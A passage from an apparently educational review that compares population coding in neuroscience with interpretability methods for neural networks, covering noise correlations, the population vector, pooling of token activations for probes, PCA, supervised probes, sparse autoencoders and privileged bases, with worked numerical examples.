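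The *signal direction* is the direction in state space in which the average activity moves when s changes. When all the neurons respond alike, the signal and the shared noise both move them up and down together. When half respond in the opposite way, the signal direction is perpendicular to the shared noise. Noise at an intermediate angle can reduce precision, but a readout can cancel it if it also discards some of the signal. No readout can remove noise exactly along the signal direction, because any weighted sum that responds to the signal also responds to this noise.

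A neuron that doesn't respond to s can still help estimate s. Suppose one neuron's activity is s + z, where z is random noise, and another's is z. The second neuron carries no information about s by itself, but subtracting its activity from the first neuron's gives s exactly.

Rumyantsev and colleagues found that most of the shared noise in the visual cortex hardly affected how well a readout could tell two stimuli apart. They recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice while the animals watched gratings tilted 30° to the left or right. The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as large as any other, but it had little effect on the readout because it was nearly perpendicular to the signal direction. A much smaller pattern, usually the third largest, lay close to the signal direction and limited the readout's accuracy.

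### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos's population vector uses both addition and subtraction. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest when the arm moves in a particular direction, the neuron's *preferred direction*, and more slowly as the movement turns away from it. For each neuron, let cᵢ be an arrow of length 1 pointing in its preferred direction, rᵢ its firing rate and bᵢ its average rate over all directions. The population vector is

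P = (r₁ − b₁)c₁ + (r₂ − b₂)c₂ + … + (r_N − b_N)c_N.

A neuron that fires faster than average pulls the sum, P, towards its preferred direction, and one that fires slower than average pushes P the opposite way. The direction of P is the estimated direction of movement.

Take four neurons with preferred directions of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each fires at 20 + 10 cos(θ − preferred direction) spikes per second when the arm moves in direction θ. For a movement at 30°:

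| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus average | Contribution to P (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15 | −5 | (0, 5) |

The contributions add up to (17.3, 10), which points at 30°. No single neuron's firing rate could have determined this direction. The second neuron, for example, fires at 25 spikes per second for movements at both 30° and 150°.

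If the first neuron fires 4 spikes per second too fast, the estimate moves to about 25°. If all four fire 4 spikes per second too fast, the extra contributions cancel and the estimate stays at 30°. But if noise changes all the rates to what they would normally be for a movement at 40°, the population vector points to 40°, and the error can't be detected from the rates.

Noise of this last kind produces what neuroscientists call *differential correlations*. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains why these correlations are likely to occur in the cortex. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population of neurons, so they inherit the noise in that input. An error in the input affects the whole cortical population just as a real change in the stimulus would, so adding more cortical neurons can't average it away.

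The population vector also depends on an even spread of preferred directions. If we add a second neuron that prefers 0°, the estimate for the same movement falls to about 21°, even without noise. Fitting the weights to data, as in a linear probe, can correct this bias.

### Does information level off in large populations?

If some noise lies along the signal direction, extra neurons should add almost no information beyond a certain population size. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, tried to estimate that size for the mouse visual cortex. They showed awake mice faint gratings drifting in one of eight directions, and recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in each of 16 sessions. About a third of the neurons had no clear tuning to the gratings, but they kept them because such neurons can help cancel shared noise.

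They measured how precisely a weighted sum could identify the direction, using the *linear Fisher information*:

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

Here f′ is the signal direction, a list of how much each neuron's average response changes as the stimulus changes, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the neurons' noise. The variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus is 1/I. If neurons are independent, I is the sum of their individual information.

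To test how noise correlations affected information, Kafashan and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses separately across trials on which the mouse had seen the same direction. Each neuron kept the same set of responses, but each shuffled trial now combined responses from different real trials, so the neurons no longer varied together. Information grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the shuffled data, but more slowly in the real data, where each added neuron contributed less on average than the one before.

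The real data closely fitted the formula

I_N = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞),

where c is the information each neuron would add without the limiting noise and I∞ is the ceiling. Turned upside down, the formula says that the variance of the estimate is 1/(cN) + 1/I∞. The first part shrinks as neurons are added, and the second comes from noise along the signal direction. The mean of equally correlated neurons behaves in the same way, since its variance can be written as σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ.

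To find how many neurons are needed for 95% of the ceiling, set I_N = 0.95 I∞. Then

1/(cN) = 1/(0.95 I∞) − 1/I∞ = 1/(19 I∞), so N = 19·I∞/c.

Kafashan and colleagues estimated that this would take tens of thousands of neurons. Their conservative figure was about 48,000, for a population precise enough to distinguish directions 1° apart, which is probably finer than mice can manage. The mouse's primary visual cortex has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, many more than the estimate requires.

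The equally correlated model gives a rough idea of how weak the limiting noise must be. With ρ = 0.1, the model reaches 95% of its ceiling with only 171 neurons. For it to need 48,000 neurons, ρ would have to be about 0.0004. Researchers usually measure noise correlations at least 25 times larger than that, so most of the correlation they measure probably does not limit the information.

Other researchers have reported limits at much smaller numbers of neurons. In Rumyantsev and colleagues' data, information about the gratings levelled off at about 1,000 neurons. Hazon and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region that represents an animal's location, as mice ran along a 120-centimetre track. They estimated a mouse's position from the activity of its neurons with a typical error of 9.4 cm, which fell to 5.2 cm when they shuffled the trials.

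#### The Janelia recordings

In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and used regression to give each neuron a weight. The weighted sums, which they called "super-neurons", could distinguish gratings whose angles differed by only 0.35°. Mice do almost 100 times worse in behavioural tests. The researchers concluded that the parts of the brain that use the visual signals, rather than noise in the signals, limit what mice can discriminate.

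Rumyantsev and colleagues had found a much closer match between neurons and behaviour. They estimated that mouse neurons could just distinguish gratings tilted 2.4° to either side of vertical, close to the 2.3° predicted by behavioural studies of visual acuity, but they thought such close agreement was probably a coincidence. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the Janelia work, suspects that the findings differ because the other studies recorded fewer neurons. Researchers can measure finer differences by recording more neurons and showing more stimuli.

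Kafashan and colleagues proposed another reason why the Janelia results differed from theirs. The Janelia microscope scanned the neurons about 3 times per second, compared with 30 times in their study, and slower scanning adds recording noise. If this extra noise is independent between neurons, it lowers c but leaves I∞ unchanged, so N = 19·I∞/c increases. This could explain why information levelled off so late in the Janelia recordings. It can't explain why the readouts were so precise, because extra noise reduces precision.

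The information may also have no ceiling. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) reanalysed Janelia recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from five mice. They measured how the noise in each direction of state space grew with the number of neurons, and how closely each direction lined up with the signal. Enough of the signal lay in the quieter directions for the information to grow without limit, though more slowly than the number of neurons. In one mouse, their fitted curve implied that quadrupling the number of neurons would roughly double the information.

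| Study | What the neurons encoded | Neurons recorded together | Where information levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | Angle of a grating | 1,031 to 2,191 | About 1,000 neurons |
| Hazon and colleagues | Position on a track | 151 to 497 | 346 to 1,402 neurons |
| Kafashan and colleagues | Direction of motion | 273 to 386 | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Moosavi and colleagues | Angle of a grating | 17,631 to 21,469 | No limit found |

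Moosavi and colleagues point out that a curve with a ceiling can fit a limited recording very well even if the true curve never levels off. This weakens the evidence from the formula above, which Kafashan and colleagues extended to populations more than a hundred times larger than those they recorded. Rumyantsev and colleagues kept only five dimensions of the activity before measuring the information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated data with no ceiling, the measured information still levelled off. Discarding directions with little variance can lose information in real data too. Kafashan and colleagues found that the directions containing 90% of the noise variance held only 59% of the information.

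Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, by assuming that the patterns in their data continue in larger populations. In a real animal, noise in the eye must eventually limit how much information the visual cortex can carry about a stimulus. All these recordings show that neurons carry overlapping information, so doubling the population less than doubles the information. But they lead to different conclusions about whether the brain has enough neurons for the information to level off.

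### Smoothing over time

A neuron may fire only a few spikes around an event, which makes its firing rate hard to estimate from one trial. A common solution is to replace each spike with a small bell-shaped curve, a *Gaussian kernel*, and add the curves together. If the spikes occur at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the estimated rate at time t is

r(t) = Σₖ exp(−(t − tₖ)² / 2w²) / (w√(2π)).

Each curve has an area of 1, so smoothing spreads the spikes in time without changing their total number. The width w sets how far they spread. A wider curve averages over more spikes and gives a steadier estimate, but it flattens brief events.

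For a neuron that fires at random at a constant average rate r, the variance of the estimate is r/(2w√π). The table below gives the resulting error for a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second. It also shows how smoothing changes a sudden step in the firing rate and a brief burst whose rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds.

| Kernel width w | Random error (standard deviation, spikes per second) | Height of the burst after smoothing | Time for the step to go from 10% to 90% |
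|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 23.7 | 89% | 26 ms |
| 50 ms | 10.6 | 37% | 128 ms |
| 100 ms | 7.5 | 20% | 256 ms |

At 10 ms the error is larger than the rate, while at 100 ms the burst has almost disappeared. Combining neurons eases this trade-off. Averaging 100 independent neurons smoothed at 10 ms would reduce the error to 2.4 spikes per second and preserve most of the burst's height. Some methods, such as Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA), smooth over time and combine neurons in a single step.

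A Gaussian kernel estimates activity at time t using spikes from both before and after t. Smoothed activity can therefore seem to change before the neurons' firing does, which matters when a researcher wants to know whether a signal came before a decision. A kernel that uses only earlier spikes avoids this but makes changes appear late.

### Steps, ramps and single decisions

In The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries objects that neurons don't take averages. At any moment, a neuron receives only the few spikes its inputs are sending. No neuron receives a pattern that appears only when a researcher averages many trials.

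Humphries's main example comes from experiments in which monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and report which way most of them are going. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in directing the eyes, the average firing rate climbs steadily while the monkey watches, and climbs faster when the motion is clearer. This *ramping* became central evidence for the theory that neurons add up evidence until it reaches a threshold. But when researchers looked at single neurons, most did not ramp, and some of those that did become more active seemed to jump from one rate to another.

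Averaging can turn such steps into a ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second once in each trial, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in a one-second period. After 250 milliseconds it has jumped on a quarter of the trials, so the average rate is 20. After 500 milliseconds the average is 30. The average rises in a straight line, although the neuron never fires at a rate between 10 and 50.

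Single neurons fire so few spikes that it is hard to tell whether their activity ramped or stepped on a given trial. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports the same difficulty with dopamine signals. A ramp best fitted about half of the single trials and a step best fitted the other half, although other tests in the study favoured slow ramps. The paper also cites a finding that different statistical assumptions can reverse the answer, even in artificial data where the truth is known.

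Both patterns can also occur at once. If many neurons step at different times during the same trial, their total activity ramps. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a simulation study, investigated this kind of ramping population as one possibility. The ramp would be more than a product of the analysis here, because a neuron that receives input from many others adds up their activity. A brain can therefore approximately average across neurons within a trial, although it cannot average across trials.

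Joint recording can therefore resolve part of Humphries's objection. If a researcher records many similar neurons at once, combining their activity gives an estimate for a single trial from that trial alone. This was difficult in LIP because, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are scattered. Newer probes record enough neurons to include many that respond to the same part.

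In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used recordings of this kind to test the *drift-diffusion* model of decisions. In this model, the evidence for a choice moves steadily in one direction on average (the drift) but wanders at random (the diffusion). Averaging over trials keeps the drift and cancels the diffusion, because the diffusion is different on every trial. The researchers found that the combined activity of LIP neurons on single trials followed the drifting, wandering path the model predicts. Talluri and Nienborg compare this to studying how a flock of birds turns, where watching many birds at once might explain what watching one bird turn many times may not.

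Other single-trial recordings show that averaging can hide how activity changes on individual trials. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared LIP with the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP and helps trigger eye movements. The two regions had similar average activity, but their activity followed different processes on single trials. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, a model that estimated a separate firing rate for each trial predicted the spikes significantly better than the average rate did.

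These results don't settle whether the rest of the brain uses the combined signal. Humphries accepts that the total activity of many neurons may be all that matters, but argues that neuroscientists have mostly assumed this. The weights a researcher uses to combine the signals may also differ from those of the neurons that receive them.

### Averaging in artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers average over different prompts rather than reruns, to remove the effects of context rather than randomness. For the earlier unit a₁ = s + c, averaging over many sentences with singular subjects, or many with plural subjects, cancels the tone, c, and leaves the subject's number, s.

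This works only if the context is balanced. Suppose c is +2 in three-quarters of the singular sentences but in a quarter of the plural ones. The average of a₁ is then 2 for singular sentences and −2 for plural ones, a difference of 4 instead of the correct 2. Half of the apparent effect of number is due to tone, and adding more sentences from the same source won't change that. Comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in s avoids the problem.

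Balanced contexts can hide a relationship, though. The earlier unit b = s × c then averages zero for singular and plural sentences alike.

#### Pooling over tokens

Language models raise a similar problem within a single text, because they produce a separate activation vector for each token. A linear probe can give every token a score, but deciding whether the whole text has some property requires a single number. The simplest choice is the mean score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes this as

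score = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w is the probe's weights and n is the number of tokens. Since the probe is linear, averaging the vectors first and then scoring the result gives the same number.

The mean works well for a weak signal spread over the whole text but badly for a strong signal in one place. Suppose a text has 400 tokens whose scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If one token's score rises by 10, the mean rises by only 0.025, which is too small to notice, while the maximum score jumps from about 3 to about 10. If every token's score rises by 0.3 instead, the mean rises by six of its standard deviations, while the maximum rises by less than one of its own. Scores of neighbouring tokens are rarely independent in real text, so the mean will usually be noisier than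 this.

Several methods fall between these extremes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists a maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in a short moving window and takes the highest average. It also lists softmax pooling, a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens count for more, and attention pooling, which learns how to weight the tokens. Another option is to use only the last token. In most language models each token can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, so only the last position has access to the whole text. That position may not retain everything, though, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

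*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods, one of which turned out to duplicate the mean, on three language models. It covered 17 properties of text, such as an academic tone or hedging, and most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. For each method, Agarwal pooled the activations, trained a linear probe on them, and measured the probability that the probe would score a passage with the property above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

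The best method was a two-level mean (an average of averages), which scored 0.780 overall, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The difference is small partly because six properties were so easy to detect that every method scored above 0.9 on them. On six properties of medium difficulty, the two-level mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token's results also varied more between models.

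The best method depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used language models to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text. Using the last token worked best for environmental topics, but taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics, perhaps because only a few tokens carried a strong signal. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), averaging across tokens did poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative ones, and softmax pooling often put most of the weight on a single token.

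A probe's performance also depends on which token positions it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token and used them to score every token in the text. Taking the maximum of these scores was worse than using the last token alone in every case. But activations at other positions can have different means and variation, so a direction that works at the last token may not suit them. The result suggests caution in applying a probe to new positions, but it doesn't show how well the maximum would do with a probe trained on all the tokens.

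In Agarwal's tests, the pooling method mattered much less than the method of constructing the direction. Switching from last-token pooling to the best pooling method raised the overall score by 0.016, while two common ways of constructing a direction differed by about 0.15.

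## Choosing directions in the population's activity

An average gives every unit the same weight, and a population vector takes its weights from each neuron's preferred direction. Other methods find the weights by solving an optimisation problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activity varies most. Supervised methods find the direction that best recovers a variable the researcher has labelled. Sparse dictionary learning finds a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. These methods can produce very different directions from the same data.

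### Directions of greatest variance

PCA needs only activation vectors, without labels. The researcher subtracts each unit's mean and computes the covariance matrix C, which has the units' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. A readout with weights v then has variance vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction that maximises

vᵀCv, where v has length 1.

Without the limit on length, larger weights would always give more variance. Each later component maximises variance among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, which satisfy Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v.

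In the earlier example, the units a₁ = s + c and a₂ = s − c both have variance 5. Their covariance is Var(s) − Var(c) = 1 − 4 = −3, so

C = [[5, −3], [−3, 5]].

Multiplying (1, −1) by C gives (8, −8), and multiplying (1, 1) by C gives (2, 2), so these are the two eigenvectors.

| Component | Direction | Readout | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −1)/√2 | √2 c | 8 | 80% |
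| Second | (1, 1)/√2 | √2 s | 2 | 20% |

The first component tracks the sentence's tone, which nobody measured. The subject's number, s, is encoded entirely in the second component. A researcher who kept just enough components to explain 80% of the variance would lose s.

Large variance therefore shows only that something affects the units strongly and varies a lot in the chosen inputs, not that the direction is important. If tone took the values +1 and −1, the variance would be 2 in every direction, and PCA's choice of components would be arbitrary. If tone varied even less, number would come first. The order of the components can change in this way even though the units still compute the same thing.

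The first component also depends on the scale of each unit. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses an earlier finding that a few coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. A coordinate that varied 20 times as widely as the rest would have 400 times their variance and would dominate the first component. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation prevents this, but it wouldn't help recover s in the example, where the two units already have equal variance.

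PCA works well when many neurons share a few patterns. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020), Humphries describes recordings from the sea slug *Aplysia* during its escape gallop. Five to eight components, about 5% of the number of neurons, explained 80% of the variance, and adding more did not improve predictions of the motor output. Humphries also warns about "soloist" neurons, whose activity is largely independent of the rest and so contributes little to the leading components. Modelling work suggests that in the visual cortex these neurons respond most consistently to stimuli, so dropping the small components as noise could remove some of the most reliable signals.

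PCA also assumes that activity lies on or near a flat surface. The joint activity of neurons that track which way a mouse's head is pointing forms a loop. A single angle gives the position on the loop, but PCA needs at least two components to describe the loop. The number of components is therefore an upper limit on the number of variables behind the activity.

A researcher with labels can check for a lost variable by testing every component, even the small ones, against those labels. Repeating the analysis on different inputs will show whether the leading components depend on the original choice of inputs.

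### Directions fitted to a known variable

Supervised methods need a label for each activation vector. The simplest subtracts the average activation vector for one label from the average for the other. In the example, the averages are (1, 1) for singular subjects and (−1, −1) for plural ones. Their difference, (2, 2), points in the direction that gives s.

Neuroscientists call such a direction a *coding direction* or *coding dimension*. *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings* (Stringer and Pachitariu, 2024) describes a common way to build one, which is to average the activity of the neurons that respond more to one condition, then subtract the average activity of those that respond more to the other. Because estimates of single neurons' preferences are noisy, the paper suggests reducing the noise first, for instance with PCA. This again risks discarding a small component that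 matters.

Linear regression instead chooses the weights w and a constant k that minimise the squared error

Σ(s − wᵀa − k)².

The solution is w = C⁻¹ Cov(a, s), where Cov(a, s) lists each unit's covariance with s. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight given to directions with a large variance. In the example, Cov(a, s) = (1, 1) and

C⁻¹ = (1/16) × [[5, 3], [3, 5]],

so w = (½, ½), and the readout (a₁ + a₂)/2 equals s exactly.

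Both methods find the right direction here because tone is balanced. Suppose, as in the earlier averaging example, that c is +2 in three-quarters of the singular sentences but only a quarter of the plural ones. The averages become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference points along unit 1 alone. The sign of that readout follows tone, so it gives the right number only 75% of the time. Regression still finds (½, ½) because it accounts for how the units vary together. But if only a₁ were available, regression would also rely on tone to predict number.

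For labels with two categories, a linear probe usually uses logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀa + k))),

and chooses the weights that minimise

−Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for one category and 0 for the other. If a direction separates the categories perfectly, as in the example, larger weights always reduce this loss further. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the size of the weights. Regression with many units often needs a similar penalty, a method known as *ridge regression*.

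A supervised direction can reveal changes that PCA might miss. Ebitz and Hayden describe a 2010 experiment in which Cohen and Maunsell found the direction associated with attention in V4, an area of the visual cortex. The activity's position along this direction on a single trial predicted how accurately and quickly the animal detected a subtle change in the stimulus.

The most common failure is overfitting. A probe with n weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of n + 1 examples. With 768 numbers per sentence, it could fit random labels for 769 sentences. As with the earlier regressions, accuracy should be measured on separate test examples. Sentences from the same document should all go in the training set or all in the test set, because they share more than the label.

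A probe can also fail because the relationship isn't linear, as with the earlier unit b = s × c. Supervised methods can't find a variable that nobody has labelled. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires a separate test.

### Directions that are rarely active

PCA finds at most as many directions as there are units, all perpendicular to one another. In superposition, there are more features than units, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. In the earlier example, two units stored three features, A, B and C, in directions 120° apart. If the features are independent and equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot find any of them. A probe could find each feature, but only with labels for it.

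Sparse dictionaries can find such directions without labels by assuming that few features are active at once. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Its encoder computes a list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e),

where W_e is a matrix of weights, b_d and b_e are constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list usually has many more entries than there are units. The decoder then reconstructs the original activations as

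â = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, usually with length 1. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + α Σfᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages most features to stay at zero. A *TopK* SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

For the three features in two units, setting the encoder weights to the feature directions and the constants to zero gives the earlier readouts, with negative ones set to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the units' activations from them:

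| Active features | Unit activations | SAE feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

The penalty adds a small error even when only one feature is active. If that feature has a true strength of 1 and its activation is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + αf, which is lowest at f = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9.

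An SAE can recover the wrong features if the right ones are not sparse. In the original two-unit example, number and tone are not sparse because they affect every sentence. A dictionary with separate directions for singular, plural, positive tone and negative tone would represent the activations (3, −1) as √2 of "singular" plus 2√2 of "positive tone", with a penalty of 4.24α. A dictionary with one direction for each of the four combinations would need only one activation of √10, with a penalty of 3.16α. Both can reconstruct the data exactly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, whose features mean things like "singular with a positive tone". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites several projects that study such limits, including whether SAEs learn these combined features and whether they miss expected ones.

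Probes and SAEs usually rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a network represents concepts as directions and adds them together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if a sentence's representation were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They found that activations in seven language models were close to sums in which each term combines a word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. A linear readout of such a sum can often recover which word fills a given role. But a direction that represents only the presence of "cats" would not show whether the cats are chasing or being chased.

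Neuroscientists also use sparse methods to separate mixed responses. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a method that models a neuron's activity over time as a sum of brief responses to occasional events. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. PCA captures patterns across a whole dataset and doesn't split one neuron's response in this way.

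### Unit axes and random directions

A unit's own axis is also a direction, and a researcher can use it without fitting anything. Researchers have disagreed about whether these axes deserve attention since 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions in vision networks looked as interpretable as single units. They inspected only the images that activated each unit or direction most, and the later work on BERT showed that top examples can easily suggest a meaning.

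Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran a more demanding test in *Network Dissection*, using images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of its activations and measured how well these overlapped with each concept. They then randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, although the rotation lost no information, because the next layer could reverse it. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that single units also matched most concepts better than combinations from the rotated axes did.

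This result makes sense for a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the axes, so they form a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It used activation functions designed to privilege a different set of axes, and after training the activations clustered around the new axes.

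Even so, a privileged basis doesn't guarantee one feature per unit, because superposition pushes features away from the unit axes, as *Toy Models of Superposition* explains.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that a hard task can force the units of different networks to match. Each ReLU unit creates a kink where its input crosses zero. If two networks' activities are linear transformations of each other both before and after the ReLU, these kinks must line up. Any unit whose kink affects the task then matches a unit in the other network, apart from its scale. If solving the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d, at least m/d of the layer must match. The activities of two real networks are never exactly linear transformations of each other, so the paper also proves approximate versions of these results.

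#### The residual stream

The theory doesn't cover a transformer's residual stream, which has no nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. Rotating the whole stream by R therefore changes nothing if every matrix W that reads from it becomes WRᵀ, because

(WRᵀ)(Ra) = Wa,

and the matrices that write to it change to match. In principle, the unit axes are arbitrary.

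Elhage and colleagues found that the coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary in practice. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They measured how common extreme values were using *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of each activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The real values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

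The researchers ruled out the model's normalisation step and largely ruled out rounding errors. That left them suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Models trained with extra rotations between the stream and the blocks performed just as well, so transformers don't need these special axes. Later, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reported that the privileged basis disappeared when a small language model was trained with plain gradient descent, which strongly supports Adam as the cause.

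The practical effect on meaning seems to be small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models, or the equivalent running state in the three that were not transformers. Using some of 627 sentences, they matched each unit in one model to the best-correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. They used the same method to match units to brain scans of people reading the sentences, and to properties of words and grammar.

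| What the units were matched to | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units in other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better than random ones in every pair of models and, for both brain experiments, in all 12 models. They also did better on average for every set of linguistic properties, by 0.018 to 0.054. But a rotation optimised for the match always did better than the original axes, usually by a wide margin. In models saved at different stages of training, the original axes' advantage over random ones grew from about 0.003 to 0.014, so most of it comes from training.

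Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. A single residual-stream coordinate is only slightly more informative than a random direction. The case for analysing single units is much stronger inside the MLP block, where researchers have also used them to trace circuits.

### SAE features and units in a one-layer transformer

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the best-known early comparison of SAE features with units, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units. The comparison was a fair test of the units because it was made inside an MLP block. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

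The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had first tried to train models with cleaner units, but the units stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with an example of a single on/off unit and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the unit responds to just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic unit therefore gives better predictions, even without superposition.

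They therefore trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from an ordinary model, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated features and units without knowing which were which. The rater scored 412 sets of examples from 162 features and units, drawn from the whole activation range rather than only the top. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a zero meant that the rater could not suggest what a unit represented.

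The company's language model Claude gave similar results. Given only a written description of a feature, Claude predicted with 74% accuracy which tokens the feature would make more likely, compared with 58% for units and 50% for guessing. This test was useful because the SAE was trained without information about the features' effects on the output.

The study made a strong case that these features were easier to understand than this model's units. However, it had only one human rater, and the features matched their descriptions less well at low activations. The features also didn't capture everything in the block. When the researchers replaced the block's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block normally provides. With the largest SAE they reported, it kept 94.5%.

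### How reliable SAE features are

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but they also change the features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in their smallest dictionary, three in the dictionary of 4,096 features, and many more in one of 16,384. They called this *feature splitting*. Another 2023 study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found separate features for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". The number of features found depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so it is not a count of the concepts in the model.

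Features can also differ between SAEs of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 46° of it (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

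They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
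| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

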